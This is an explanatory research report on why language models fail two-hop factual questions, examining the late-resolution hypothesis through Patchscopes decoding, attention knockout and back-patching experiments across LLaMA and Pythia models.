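# Late resolution of the bridge entity as an explanation of failed two-hop answers in language models

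## Two-hop questions and how a transformer recalls a fact

A two-hop query is a question whose answer requires chaining two facts. For example, completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires getting from the song to John Lennon, whom the sentence never names, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Large language models often get such sentences wrong even when they have both facts. A model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, but complete the combined sentence with some other name. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), the source of this example, proposes that the model works out "John Lennon" too deep inside the network to look up his spouse.

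This failure is well established. Researchers call it the compositionality gap, a term that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits to Press and colleagues. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) notes that increasing model size alone has not closed the gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered nearly every single-fact question, but only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions, depending on the model and the phrasing. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge entity instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

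Some models fail far more combined questions than others, and the gap is hard to explain by patchy knowledge of the individual facts, even though a model may answer a simple question correctly partly by luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) guarded against such luck by counting a fact as known only if the model answered consistently across several paraphrases, and by checking each sub-question separately. Three models with almost the same score for stable knowledge (88 to 90%) then failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the simplest combined questions. Each rate is based on at most 25 questions, however, and the questions ask which of two events came first, so they have no bridge entity.

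### The parts of a two-hop query

A fact can be written as a triple of an entity, a relation, and the entity that the relation leads to. A two-hop query joins (e1, r1, e2) to (e2, r2, e3). In the running example, e1 is Imagine, r1 is "performer", e2 is John Lennon, r2 is "spouse" and e3 is Yoko Ono. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used the same notation for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and called e2 the bridge entity. In our example, Imagine is the first entity, John Lennon is the bridge entity and Yoko Ono is the answer entity.

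Latent composition means answering such a query without first writing out the bridge entity. Whether models do this matters in practice, as Yang and colleagues point out. A model that composes facts needs to store each of them only once, and a correction to one fact can carry over to every question that depends on it. If the model has instead memorised "Imagine, performer's spouse, Yoko Ono" as a single fact, correcting the underlying facts doesn't change it.

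Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Throughout this report, t1 is the last token of the first entity's name, here the end of "Imagine", and t2 is the last token of the whole query, here "is". The model predicts the next word at t2.

### Layers and hidden states

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. LLaMA 3 8B has 32 layers and LLaMA 3 70B has 80. The vector that the network holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer consists of an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which transforms each token's vector alone. Both add their output to the vector that came in. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

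$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention sublayer's contribution and $m$ the MLP sublayer's. After the top layer the network converts the vector at t2 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the song, so the vector at t1 can already contain information about "spouse" and "performer". In "Imagine's performer's spouse is", the song comes first, so the vector at its name forms without information about either relation. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) study this second word order in *Back Attention* and describe it as harder for that reason.

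The dispute depends on a second restriction. Each layer has its own weights, and the layers run once each, in order, to compute the next token. Layer 5 therefore cannot use what layer 20 computes in the same pass.

### How a model recalls one fact

The standard account of how a model completes a single-fact prompt such as "The spouse of John Lennon is" dates from 2022 and 2023.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. They ran the model three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". The first run was normal, and they recorded every hidden state. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third they kept the noise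 but restored one clean hidden state. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points, close to half the loss. Restoring only one sublayer's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP sublayers and only up to 1.6 for attention sublayers.

Meng and colleagues concluded from this that MLP sublayers in the middle of the network act as a kind of memory. These sublayers take in the vector for a subject and output properties of that subject, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP sublayers could store any given fact equally well. That would help a second lookup, but only if it starts before the end of the middle layers.

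In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J recall a fact in three steps.

1. MLP sublayers in the early layers enrich the last token of the subject's name with attributes. To measure this, the researchers projected the vector onto the vocabulary and counted how many of its 50 top words had to do with the subject; the share climbed to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers cut it by about 88%, against less than 30% for attention sublayers.
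2. The relation reaches the final token. Blocking the final token from attending to the words of the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, and the damage peaked at lower layers than it did for the subject.
3. The final token draws the wanted attribute out of the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. In 68% of queries, the top word in at least one attention sublayer's contribution to the final token was the very answer that the model went on to give.

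In this account, the vector at "Lennon" gains information about Liverpool, the Beatles, Yoko Ono and much else in the early layers. The relation "spouse" then reaches the vector at "is". Some layers later, attention at "is" extracts Ono from the vector at "Lennon". This third step is more than copying, since Geva and colleagues found that the right attribute ranked around 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's vector before attention brought it to the top. Extraction also depends on the enrichment of the subject's vector. When they gave attention the vector from an early layer instead of the later one, extraction fell by up to half.

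Work from 2025 and 2026 has kept the order of these steps but qualified nearly everything else about them. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested the order in four newer models by moving the final token's hidden state from one prompt to another. If the state comes from a prompt about the language of France and goes into one about the capital of France, an answer of "French" means that the relation was transferred. If it comes from a prompt about Japan's capital, an answer of "Tokyo" means that the entity was transferred. The relation began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the entity did; in Llama-3-8B, this happened at layers 10 and 20 of 32, respectively. The entity was already represented at its own token, where swapping it changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases even in early layers. Agarwal did not test two-hop queries.

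The idea that early MLP sublayers do the enriching does not hold for every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the earlier experiments on a wider set of models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the pattern, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention sublayers contributed more than the MLP sublayers. In both groups, the enriching still happens in the early layers. For facts that change with the date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two parallel routes to the answer, only one of which runs through the subject's last token.

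Two other revisions bear on the Lennon problem because they concern how late in its layers a model can still recall facts. In Llama2-7B, *Back Attention* places general knowledge about an entity in roughly layers 7 to 20, but finds another kind of storage in layers 20 to 31, at the relation's token and the final token. For example, the vector at "Mozart's" is identical in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is", because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens. That vector can encode both Maria and Leopold, but not which one the prompt asks for. Yu and colleagues find that deeper layers select the answer at later tokens, using knowledge stored in those layers.

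Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the entity's vectors at a given layer and fed the frozen copy to every layer above. They looked for the lowest layer at which they could do this without losing the answer. On average, it was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then searched for other sets of layers that could recall the same fact, and found one for about 80% of facts. These alternative sets ended at layers 14 and 18 on average. So recall normally finishes early in the network, but layers well above that point can often do it if forced to. The paper leaves open whether a model ever uses these alternatives without intervention.

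### Why a second lookup is awkward

In "The spouse of John Lennon is", Lennon's name has its own tokens, which every layer can process. The two-hop query doesn't contain his name, so the network has to build a representation of him from "performer" and "Imagine", which takes some of its layers.

Suppose the bridge entity, Lennon, becomes available at layer $b$ of a network with $L$ layers. With the one-hop prompt, all $L$ layers can be used to process "Lennon". With the two-hop prompt, only the last $L - b$ remain, and these come too late if recall normally happens in the early layers. For example, suppose layers 3 to 10 turn "Lennon" into a vector rich in facts about him, but the network only identifies Lennon in layer 12. The fact about his spouse is in the weights, and the one-hop prompt retrieves it, but the two-hop computation has already passed the layers that store it. To answer, the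 model needs a second copy of the fact in the later layers, or some other way to recall it there.

Writing "John Lennon" out as text removes the difficulty, because the name then has its own tokens, which the model processes from the first layer. This happens in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu and colleagues found that turning on chain of thought cut the remaining failures in date-comparison tests by a factor of three to five. This result is consistent with the failures coming from limited depth rather than missing knowledge, but it also fits other explanations, since written steps help in many ways besides adding depth.

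An early result also hinted that the trouble lies with the second hop. Yang and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that signs of the first hop grew clearly stronger with size, while signs of the second stayed about the same.

### Three claims

According to the late-resolution account, the bridge entity becomes available only when the remaining layers can no longer retrieve the second fact. Biran and colleagues proposed that this "could" explain failures and "sometimes" does, and supported the proposal with back-patching, an experiment that copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one. The account combines three claims that need different evidence.

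1. The second hop waits for the first. The model finds Yoko Ono by way of John Lennon, and only after it has him.
2. In failed queries the bridge entity arrives later than in successful ones.
3. The layers that remain after it arrives cannot retrieve the second fact.

Some of these three claims can be true while others are false. If a model works strictly in sequence but recalls facts perfectly well in its upper layers, the first claim is true, the third is false, and the failures need another cause. Late arrival might be real but only a symptom. An obscure song, for example, could take longer to resolve and also yield a weaker trace of its performer, and the weak trace could cause the failure. If Lennon arrives equally late in successes and failures, the second claim is false, but the third could still be true if the upper layers hold some facts and not others. The first claim could also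 be false for queries that a model answers from a memorised shortcut, while all three are true for the rest.

The second claim also depends on what "arrives" means. It could refer to the layer where a researcher can first read the name Lennon out of a hidden state, or the layer where that state first affects the answer, and these may be different layers. Hochman and colleagues tried to read entity names from the layers that recall passes through, using Patchscopes, a method that patches a hidden state into a separate prompt and reads what the model then writes about it. They succeeded for only 13% of the normal routes in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 9% in Qwen3 8B, although the model had recalled the fact correctly every time. A model can evidently use an entity without ever holding it in a form that Patchscopes can name, so a late reading may mean that the model resolved Lennon late, or only that the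 method could not read the name earlier.

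## Locating the two hops inside the network

The late-resolution explanation assumes that the model resolves the bridge entity at all. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of this in early 2024. A few months later, Biran and colleagues tried to locate each hop at particular layers and tokens. Their measurements are the main evidence that the second hop starts only after the first is resolved, and that it starts later in queries that fail.

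### Signs of both hops

Yang and colleagues built 45,595 pairs of prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each pair contains a two-hop prompt, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and its one-hop counterpart, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

To detect the first hop they defined an entity recall score. It takes the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" after some layer $\ell$ and converts it into word probabilities, as if $\ell$ were the top layer. The score is the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name:

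$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2) = \log\,\text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_{e_2}$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that the network normally applies after its last layer to score every token in the vocabulary, and the subscript selects the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Reading an intermediate vector this way is called vocabulary projection.

The score means little on its own, so Yang and colleagues compared it across prompts. They replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", which Wonder didn't sing, and checked whether the original prompt gave him the higher score. By chance, the original prompt would score higher half the time. At the best layer, it scored higher for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, 72% in the 13-billion model and 78% in the 70-billion model.

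They also kept the song and changed the relation, for instance from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". The original prompt gave the bridge entity a higher score in 63%, 64% and 76% of cases. This comparison is more informative because the early layers add a subject's attributes to its vector, so the vector for "Superstition" probably contains something about Stevie Wonder whatever the relation is. If his score is higher when the relation is "the singer of", the model is also using the relation.

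The test for the second hop is less direct. It uses a consistency score, which measures how similar the model's next-word predictions are for the two-hop and one-hop prompts:

$$\text{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{2H}, p_{1H}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{1H}, p_{2H})$$

where $p_{2H}$ and $p_{1H}$ are the two sets of predicted probabilities and $H$ is the cross-entropy between them. Yang and colleagues then calculated what would happen if they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall of Stevie Wonder fastest. If the model uses Wonder to find his mother, strengthening him should make the two predictions more alike. At the best layer it did so for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, again against a chance level of 50%.

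The evidence for the second hop is weaker than for the first, and may be weaker than the percentages suggest. The test records only whether consistency would go up or down, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect also peaks at layer 30, and the layers run from 0 to 31. That leaves one layer in which a change at t1 can affect the prediction at t2, which is very little room for the kind of lookup that Geva and colleagues described for single facts. However, Yang and colleagues followed only one possible route through the network and changed one layer at a time, so they regard their figures as a possible lower bound.

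The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of question. When the prompt asked for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the evidence for each hop exceeded 80% in all three models, but other kinds of question showed almost none.

### The queries of Biran and colleagues

Biran and colleagues studied where in the network each hop happens and whether this differs between correct and incorrect answers. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata. They first chose bridge entities with many Wikidata entries, then paired a fact that leads to each entity with one that leads from it, and turned each pair into a sentence with a handwritten template.

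Biran and colleagues used two filters to remove queries that a model can answer without combining the facts. For the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", one filter deletes the first entity, leaving "The spouse of the performer is". A model that answers Yoko Ono to this may be naming a famous spouse. The other filter deletes the first relation, leaving "The spouse of Imagine is". An answer of Yoko Ono suggests that the model associates her directly with the song. They dropped every query that a model got right in either shortened form, which left between 70,334 and 74,056 queries per model. The filters can't detect whether a model has memorised the whole phrase "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", since both shortened prompts break it up.

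They then drew two subsets for each model:

- **Correct cases.** The model answers the two-hop query and also completes "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon. Biran and colleagues sampled up to 100 queries for each type of bridge entity.
- **Incorrect cases.** The model completes both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly, but fails the combined query. Here they sampled up to 50 per type.

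The six models were LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B. The correct subsets ranged from 172 queries (Pythia 12B) to 656 (LLaMA 3 70B), and the incorrect ones from 202 (Pythia 6.9B) to 595 (LLaMA 3 70B).

Unlike an incorrect case, a correct case doesn't have to pass the test on "The spouse of John Lennon is", so the correct subset can include queries that the model answers without reliably knowing the second fact. The subsets may also differ in their mix of entity types, because a type with few successes adds few cases to the correct subset. Yang and colleagues' results varied greatly with the kind of question, so a difference between the subsets could come from the questions in them.

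### Patchscopes as a decoder

Vocabulary projection works badly in early layers, where the vectors don't yet resemble predictions of the next word. Biran and colleagues therefore relied mainly on Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had introduced shortly before.

The method needs a second prompt that contains a placeholder. Biran and colleagues' prompt describes a country ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"), an actor ("Leonardo DiCaprio: Leonardo DiCaprio is an American actor") and a company ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation"), and then ends with the placeholder "x".

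1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and record the hidden state of one token after one layer, say t1 after layer 9.
2. Run the model on the second prompt, and at some layer replace the hidden state of "x" with the recorded one.
3. Let the model carry on writing. If it names and describes John Lennon, the recorded state counts as encoding John Lennon.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues demonstrated a version of this on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a model based on LLaMA. Given the last token's hidden state from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 5 it described a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with layer 6 it described Diana herself. Over these six layers, the hidden state incorporated more of the preceding words.

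Vocabulary projection is a special case of this method, in which the recorded state goes straight into the last layer with no further processing. The choice of reader strongly affects the result. In LLaMA 2 7B, Yang and colleagues' projection-based evidence for the first hop (with the song replaced) grew stronger with depth and peaked at layer 31, whereas Patchscopes first finds the bridge entity at around layer 9. These figures are not strictly comparable, since one marks the strongest signal and the other the first success, but they show that a layer of "arrival" means little without the method used to find it. For LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues show both patterns in one plot. Bridge entities appear in early layers when the decoding run has layers left to process the state, and in late layers almost only when the state goes in after the last layer.

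Patchscopes has weaknesses of its own, and three of them matter here.

The test is generous because only one generated text has to name the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues patched the state from every layer into every layer of the second prompt and sampled three texts each time, which gives about 96 texts per recorded state for a 32-layer model and about 240 for the 80-layer model. A single chance match at layer 3 therefore sets the "first decoded layer" to 3, even if the next six layers yield nothing. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup and warns that texts generated from shallow layers are noisy and can match an entity by accident. The absolute layer numbers also vary between datasets. For correctly answered two-hop questions in LLaMA 3 8B, Liu, Liu and colleagues first decoded the bridge entity from the first entity's last token at layer 4.6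 on average, whereas Biran and colleagues reported 8.9.

In the decoding run, the layers above the patch may also add information that the patched state didn't contain, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. This is a particular problem for a theory that says the model runs out of layers, because a state moved from layer 8 to layer 2 of the second prompt has some 30 layers ahead of it, more than it had in the original run. If the state combines "Imagine" and "performer" but does not yet represent Lennon, those layers may resolve it to Lennon during decoding.

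Finally, the second prompt elicits a description, so a model that has only recognised the song could describe Imagine as a song by John Lennon, producing the bridge entity's name without having resolved "the performer of". How much this matters depends on how strictly Biran and colleagues matched the text, since they define a hit only as a generation "of" the bridge entity.

These problems make hits too easy to get. Patchscopes can also miss an entity that the model goes on to use, as Hochman and colleagues found for single facts. Patchscopes is a reasonable way to compare queries within one model, as long as its errors are about equally common in both sets of queries.

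### The path from t1 to t2

The table below gives the mean layer at which Patchscopes first read each entity. The percentage in brackets is the share of queries in which it read the entity at any layer, and the means cover only those queries. The number after each model's name is its layer count.

| Model | Bridge at t1, correct | Bridge at t1, incorrect | Bridge at t2, correct | Bridge at t2, incorrect | Answer at t2, correct | Answer at t2, incorrect |
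|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 9.1 (41%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.4 (36%) | 16.2 (73%) | 17.5 (47%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 7.4 (48%) | 18.2 (34%) | 17.9 (37%) | 16.9 (71%) | 16.9 (33%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 11.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 15.3 (25%) | 13.5 (74%) | 17.2 (40%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 29.2 (57%) | 35.2 (46%) | 34.5 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) | 35.9 (50%) |
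| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 4.9 (78%) | 11.4 (75%) | 9.2 (67%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (65%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 6.3 (61%) | 12.2 (66%) | 12.9 (42%) | 13.5 (77%) | 17.2 (52%) |

In every model, the bridge entity becomes readable at t1 well before the answer becomes readable at t2. Biran and colleagues read the bridge entity at t1 in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in the lower third of the network. They read the answer at t2 in 71 to 86% of correct cases, nearer the middle of the network.

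If the model resolves Lennon at "Imagine" (t1) and predicts Ono at "is" (t2), information has to pass from t1 to t2. Biran and colleagues tested this with attention knockout, which cuts the connection between two tokens at chosen layers. Attention scores each earlier token and converts the scores into weights. Setting the score for t1 to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so t2 receives nothing directly from t1 at that layer. Biran and colleagues blocked seven consecutive layers at a time because earlier work had found that information spreads over several layers as it moves. If the model then stopped giving the right answer, they counted those layers as carrying critical information.

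They combined the knockout with two other checks. One tested whether Patchscopes could read the bridge entity at t2. The other projected the vectors that each sublayer adds at t2 onto the vocabulary and tested whether the bridge entity was the most probable word. At least one of the three checks was positive for 78 to 90% of correct queries in the four LLaMA models. The mean layer of first detection was 10.2 in LLaMA 3 8B, 12.8 in LLaMA 2 7B, 15.5 in LLaMA 2 13B and 29.1 in LLaMA 3 70B. In each model, this falls between the layer where the bridge entity becomes readable at t1 and the layer where the answer becomes readable at t2.

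The knockout shows that t2 depends on information from t1, but it doesn't identify that information. The connection could carry the bridge entity, the song or the finished answer, and knocking it out would block any of these.

Biran and colleagues also used vocabulary projection to find which sublayers at t2 make the model's final prediction the top-ranked token. In correct cases, an MLP sublayer did so in 18 to 69% of queries, depending on the model, and an attention sublayer in 10 to 29%. Geva and colleagues had found that an attention sublayer did this in 68% of single-fact queries in older models. The gap may partly reflect the different models, but it is consistent with the idea that the last step of a two-hop query involves more than copying a ready-made attribute from an earlier token. In LLaMA 3 8B, the prediction reaches the top rank at around layer 27, although Patchscopes can decode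 the answer at t2 starting around layer 13 or 14.

### Where the second lookup happens

The simplest version of the pathway runs from Lennon at t1, to Lennon at t2, to Ono at t2. The average layers don't fit this order very well. In correct cases in three of the four LLaMA models, the answer becomes readable at t2 before the bridge entity does. In LLaMA 3 70B, the answer becomes readable at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge entity at 35.2. These averages cover different sets of queries, so they don't prove that the answer comes first in any particular query. The model may also be using Lennon at t2 in a form that Patchscopes can't decode.

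Alternatively, the second lookup may begin at t1. In the templates that Biran and colleagues give as examples, the second relation comes before the first entity, so the vector at "Imagine" can already draw on "spouse". The model could therefore look up Lennon's wife at t1 and send the result to t2, without sending Lennon there first.

The table can't settle this because it has no column for the answer at t1. In two-hop questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, Liu and colleagues first read the answer at t1, the first entity's last token, at layer 5.2 on average, just after the bridge entity at layer 4.6. These readings are unfiltered and come from the shallow layers where accidental matches are a risk, so they are weak evidence for a lookup at t1. Liu and colleagues agree with Biran and colleagues that the bridge entity appears at t1 before the answer appears at t2 in two-hop queries,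 but they report that this order can break down in longer chains.

If some second lookups do happen at t1, the limit on depth changes for those queries. After Lennon appears at t1, enough layers would have to remain to complete the second lookup there and move the answer to t2. In queries with the opposite word order, such as "Imagine's performer's spouse is", the second lookup could not happen at t1, so the layer figures for one word order may not carry over to the other.

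### Is the bridge entity later in failures?

Biran and colleagues report that models generally resolve the bridge entity at higher layers when they fail, which they take as a hint that timing matters. The table shows this pattern for only some models.

The delay is clearest in LLaMA 3 8B, where the bridge entity appears at t1 on average three layers later in failures than in successes (11.9 against 8.9), nearly a tenth of the network's depth. Each mean covers roughly 170 queries, so the difference is probably not chance, although the table has no measure of spread to confirm it. The delay is 2.1 layers out of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B, 1.3 out of 36 in Pythia 12B, and 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in failures.

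One substantial delay, two small ones and three differences of half a layer or less don't show that models generally resolve the bridge entity later when they fail. Late resolution can't be what distinguishes failure from success in LLaMA 2 13B, at least on average and as measured with Patchscopes.

The means could also understate the delay, because they exclude every query in which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity. In LLaMA 2 7B, this applies to 59% of failures and 44% of successes. If the model resolved many of those bridge entities too late for the decoder to read them, the true delay would be larger than 0.2 layers. But the model may equally have failed to resolve them, or resolved them in a form the decoder couldn't read. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that decoded descriptions of rarely mentioned entities matched reference texts much less closely than those of famous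 ones. If the bridge entities in failed queries are more obscure, Patchscopes would find fewer of them regardless of when the model resolved them.

The knockout results for correct and incorrect cases can't be compared, because Biran and colleagues used a different criterion for a hit in each. In correct cases the knockout had to destroy the right answer, but incorrect cases had no right answer to destroy, so any change in the generated text counted. Swapping one wrong name for another was enough, and that is much easier to cause at low layers. The results are therefore not evidence against late resolution, even though the first sign of critical information moving to t2 came earlier in failures than in successes in three of the four LLaMA models: layer 8.1 against 12.8 in LLaMA 2 7B, 7.5 against 10.2 in LLaMA 3 8B, and 20.1 against 29.1 in LLaMA 3 70B.

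In failures, the answer entity is delayed more than the bridge entity. At t2, it becomes readable 3.7 layers later than in successes in LLaMA 3 8B, 5.2 layers later in LLaMA 3 70B and 3.7 layers later in Pythia 12B. These are the same three models in which the bridge entity is noticeably late, and the answer's delay is longer in each. This is roughly what one would expect if a late first hop pushed the second hop into less suitable layers, but it would also happen if the failed queries were harder at both steps.

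Perhaps the most surprising figures in the table are for failed queries, where Patchscopes decoded the right answer at t2 in 33 to 65% of cases. The model may have retrieved Yoko Ono and then ranked another word above her, in which case the later layers could retrieve the second fact and the failure has another cause. Or the original run may never have retrieved her, and the decoding run did because it sent a state containing Lennon and "spouse" back through lower layers that still had the fact. The late-resolution account would predict this second case. Patchscopes can't distinguish the two because it always runs the state through part of the network a second time.

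### How late is too late

*Hopping Too Late* places the first hop mostly in the early layers. In correct cases, the bridge entity becomes readable at t1 before layer 10 on average in every model except the 80-layer one, where it becomes readable about a third of the way up. Even in LLaMA 3 8B's failures, the average is layer 11.9 of 32, which leaves about twenty layers after it.

"Too late" can therefore only mean too late for the layers that can retrieve the second fact, and reading entity names out of hidden states doesn't show where those layers end. Research on single facts gives a rough idea. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, a close relative of LLaMA 3 8B, Hochman and colleagues found that normal recall ended around layer 5 on average and the alternative routes around layer 14. By that standard, Lennon becomes readable only after normal recall has ended, at layer 8.9, even in the successful queries,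 so missing normal recall isn't enough to make a query fail.

A delay from layer 8.9 to layer 11.9 could still cause a query to fail if the model loses its remaining ways of retrieving the second fact somewhere between those layers. This would have to hold for particular facts in particular models, and testing it requires an intervention that lets a failed query use the lower layers again. Biran and colleagues tried this with back-patching, which produced the right answer for up to 66% of failed queries.

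## Back-patching: returning a later state to an earlier layer

Back-patching runs a query twice and copies a hidden state from a higher layer of the first run into a lower layer of the second, giving the lower layers access to the results of the higher ones. Biran and colleagues reasoned that the lower layers must store facts, since the model regularly resolves the first hop there. If a query fails because the model identifies Lennon only above those layers, copying the later state back down should let it retrieve his spouse.

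### The procedure

The experiment takes one query and one token, either t1 or t2.

1. Run the query and record the token's hidden state after a source layer $s$.
2. Run the same query again. At a destination layer $d$, which is lower than $s$, overwrite the same token's hidden state with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and generate text by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at each step.
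4. Check whether the text gives the correct answer.
5. Repeat for every pair of layers in which $d$ is lower than $s$.

In symbols, the patch sets

$$\tilde{x}_t^{\,d} = x_t^{\,s}, \qquad d < s$$

where $t$ is the chosen token and the tilde marks the second run. Layers $d+1$ to $s$ then process that token a second time. Its path grows by $s-d$ layers, and the model needs no extra weights or training.

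A 32-layer model might, for example, give the wrong answer to "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In this example, whose layer numbers are illustrative, the vector at "is" contains both Lennon and the relation "spouse" by layer 20, but only layers 7 to 14 can turn the two into Yoko Ono. In the first run, the vector has already passed those layers. Back-patching at t2 copies the layer 20 state of "is" into layer 6 of the second run. Layers 7 to 14 then receive a vector that contains Lennon and the relation, and they retrieve Ono. The 18 layers after that can make her name the top prediction.

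A patch at t1, by contrast, gives the vector at "is" earlier access to the bridge entity but no additional layers. Suppose the vector at "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon only at layer 12, after most of the information that will pass from that token to "is" has already passed. Copying the layer 12 state into layer 5 makes Lennon available at "Imagine" seven layers earlier, so the vector at "is" can draw on it from layer 6 onwards.

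Back-patching doesn't require the researcher to know the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues contrast it on this point with two earlier repair methods, one that injects the bridge entity into the computation and one that edits the model's stored knowledge. A patch at t2 also doesn't require the researcher to know where the first entity's name ends.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had tried a related repair when they introduced Patchscopes. They split each two-hop query by hand into its two parts and moved a hidden state between them. Their test was small because Vicuna 13B got both facts right for only 46 of 1,104 queries. Destination layers 6 to 16 worked best, and patches into the source layer or a lower one succeeded more often on average than patches into a higher one. They suggest that patches into late layers fail because the model has by then processed the second relation and copied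 the result to the final token.

### Success on failed queries

Biran and colleagues applied back-patching to the incorrect cases, in which a model answers the question about each fact correctly but fails the combined query. The table shows the share of these queries that back-patching corrected in the four LLaMA models.

| Model | Layers | Layer pairs per token | Failed queries | Repaired at t1 | Repaired at t2 |
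|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 496 | 351 | 41.02% | 42.45% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 780 | 413 | 32.44% | 36.07% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 371 | 38.81% | 47.16% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 595 | 57.31% | 57.81% |

Across the six models, the rate ranged from 32.44% for LLaMA 2 13B to 66.33% for Pythia 6.9B, both at t1. The higher figure is the source of the often-quoted "up to 66%".

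A query counts as repaired if any layer pair yields the answer. Let $f_q(s,d)$ equal 1 if copying the state from layer $s$ to layer $d$ makes the model answer query $q$ correctly, and 0 otherwise. For a set $Q$ of failed queries, the reported rate is

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\ \max_{d<s}\ f_q(s,d)$$

A 32-layer model has $32 \times 31 / 2 = 496$ pairs of a later source layer and an earlier target layer for each token. A query counts as repaired whether one pair succeeds or 300 do, and a pair that repairs one query may not repair any other.

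The rate is therefore a ceiling for any method that applies a single patch to that token. Biran and colleagues identified working pairs by checking the output against the right answer, and a method would have to pick a working pair every time without that check to reach the ceiling. In their abstract, they claim only that "there exists a back-patch" that gives the correct answer in up to 66% of cases. Later summaries tend to drop this condition. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, for example, describes the patch as recovering the correct answer in up to 66% of failed queries, which reads as though one known operation fixed two thirds of them.

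With so many attempts, even a very unreliable patch can produce a high repair rate. If each of the 496 pairs had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right name, about 39% of queries would have at least one success. Real patches aren't independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar states. Successes should therefore cluster, and the same average chance per pair would repair fewer queries. We can infer very little from a 40% repair rate about how often a given patch works, though the calculation doesn't show that the repairs were luck.

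Deeper models also have more layer pairs to try, which may account for part of LLaMA 3 70B's lead over the smaller LLaMA models. But the number of pairs can't be the main influence on the rates, because LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than the 7B model and a lower repair rate, and Pythia 6.9B reached the highest rate with 496 pairs.

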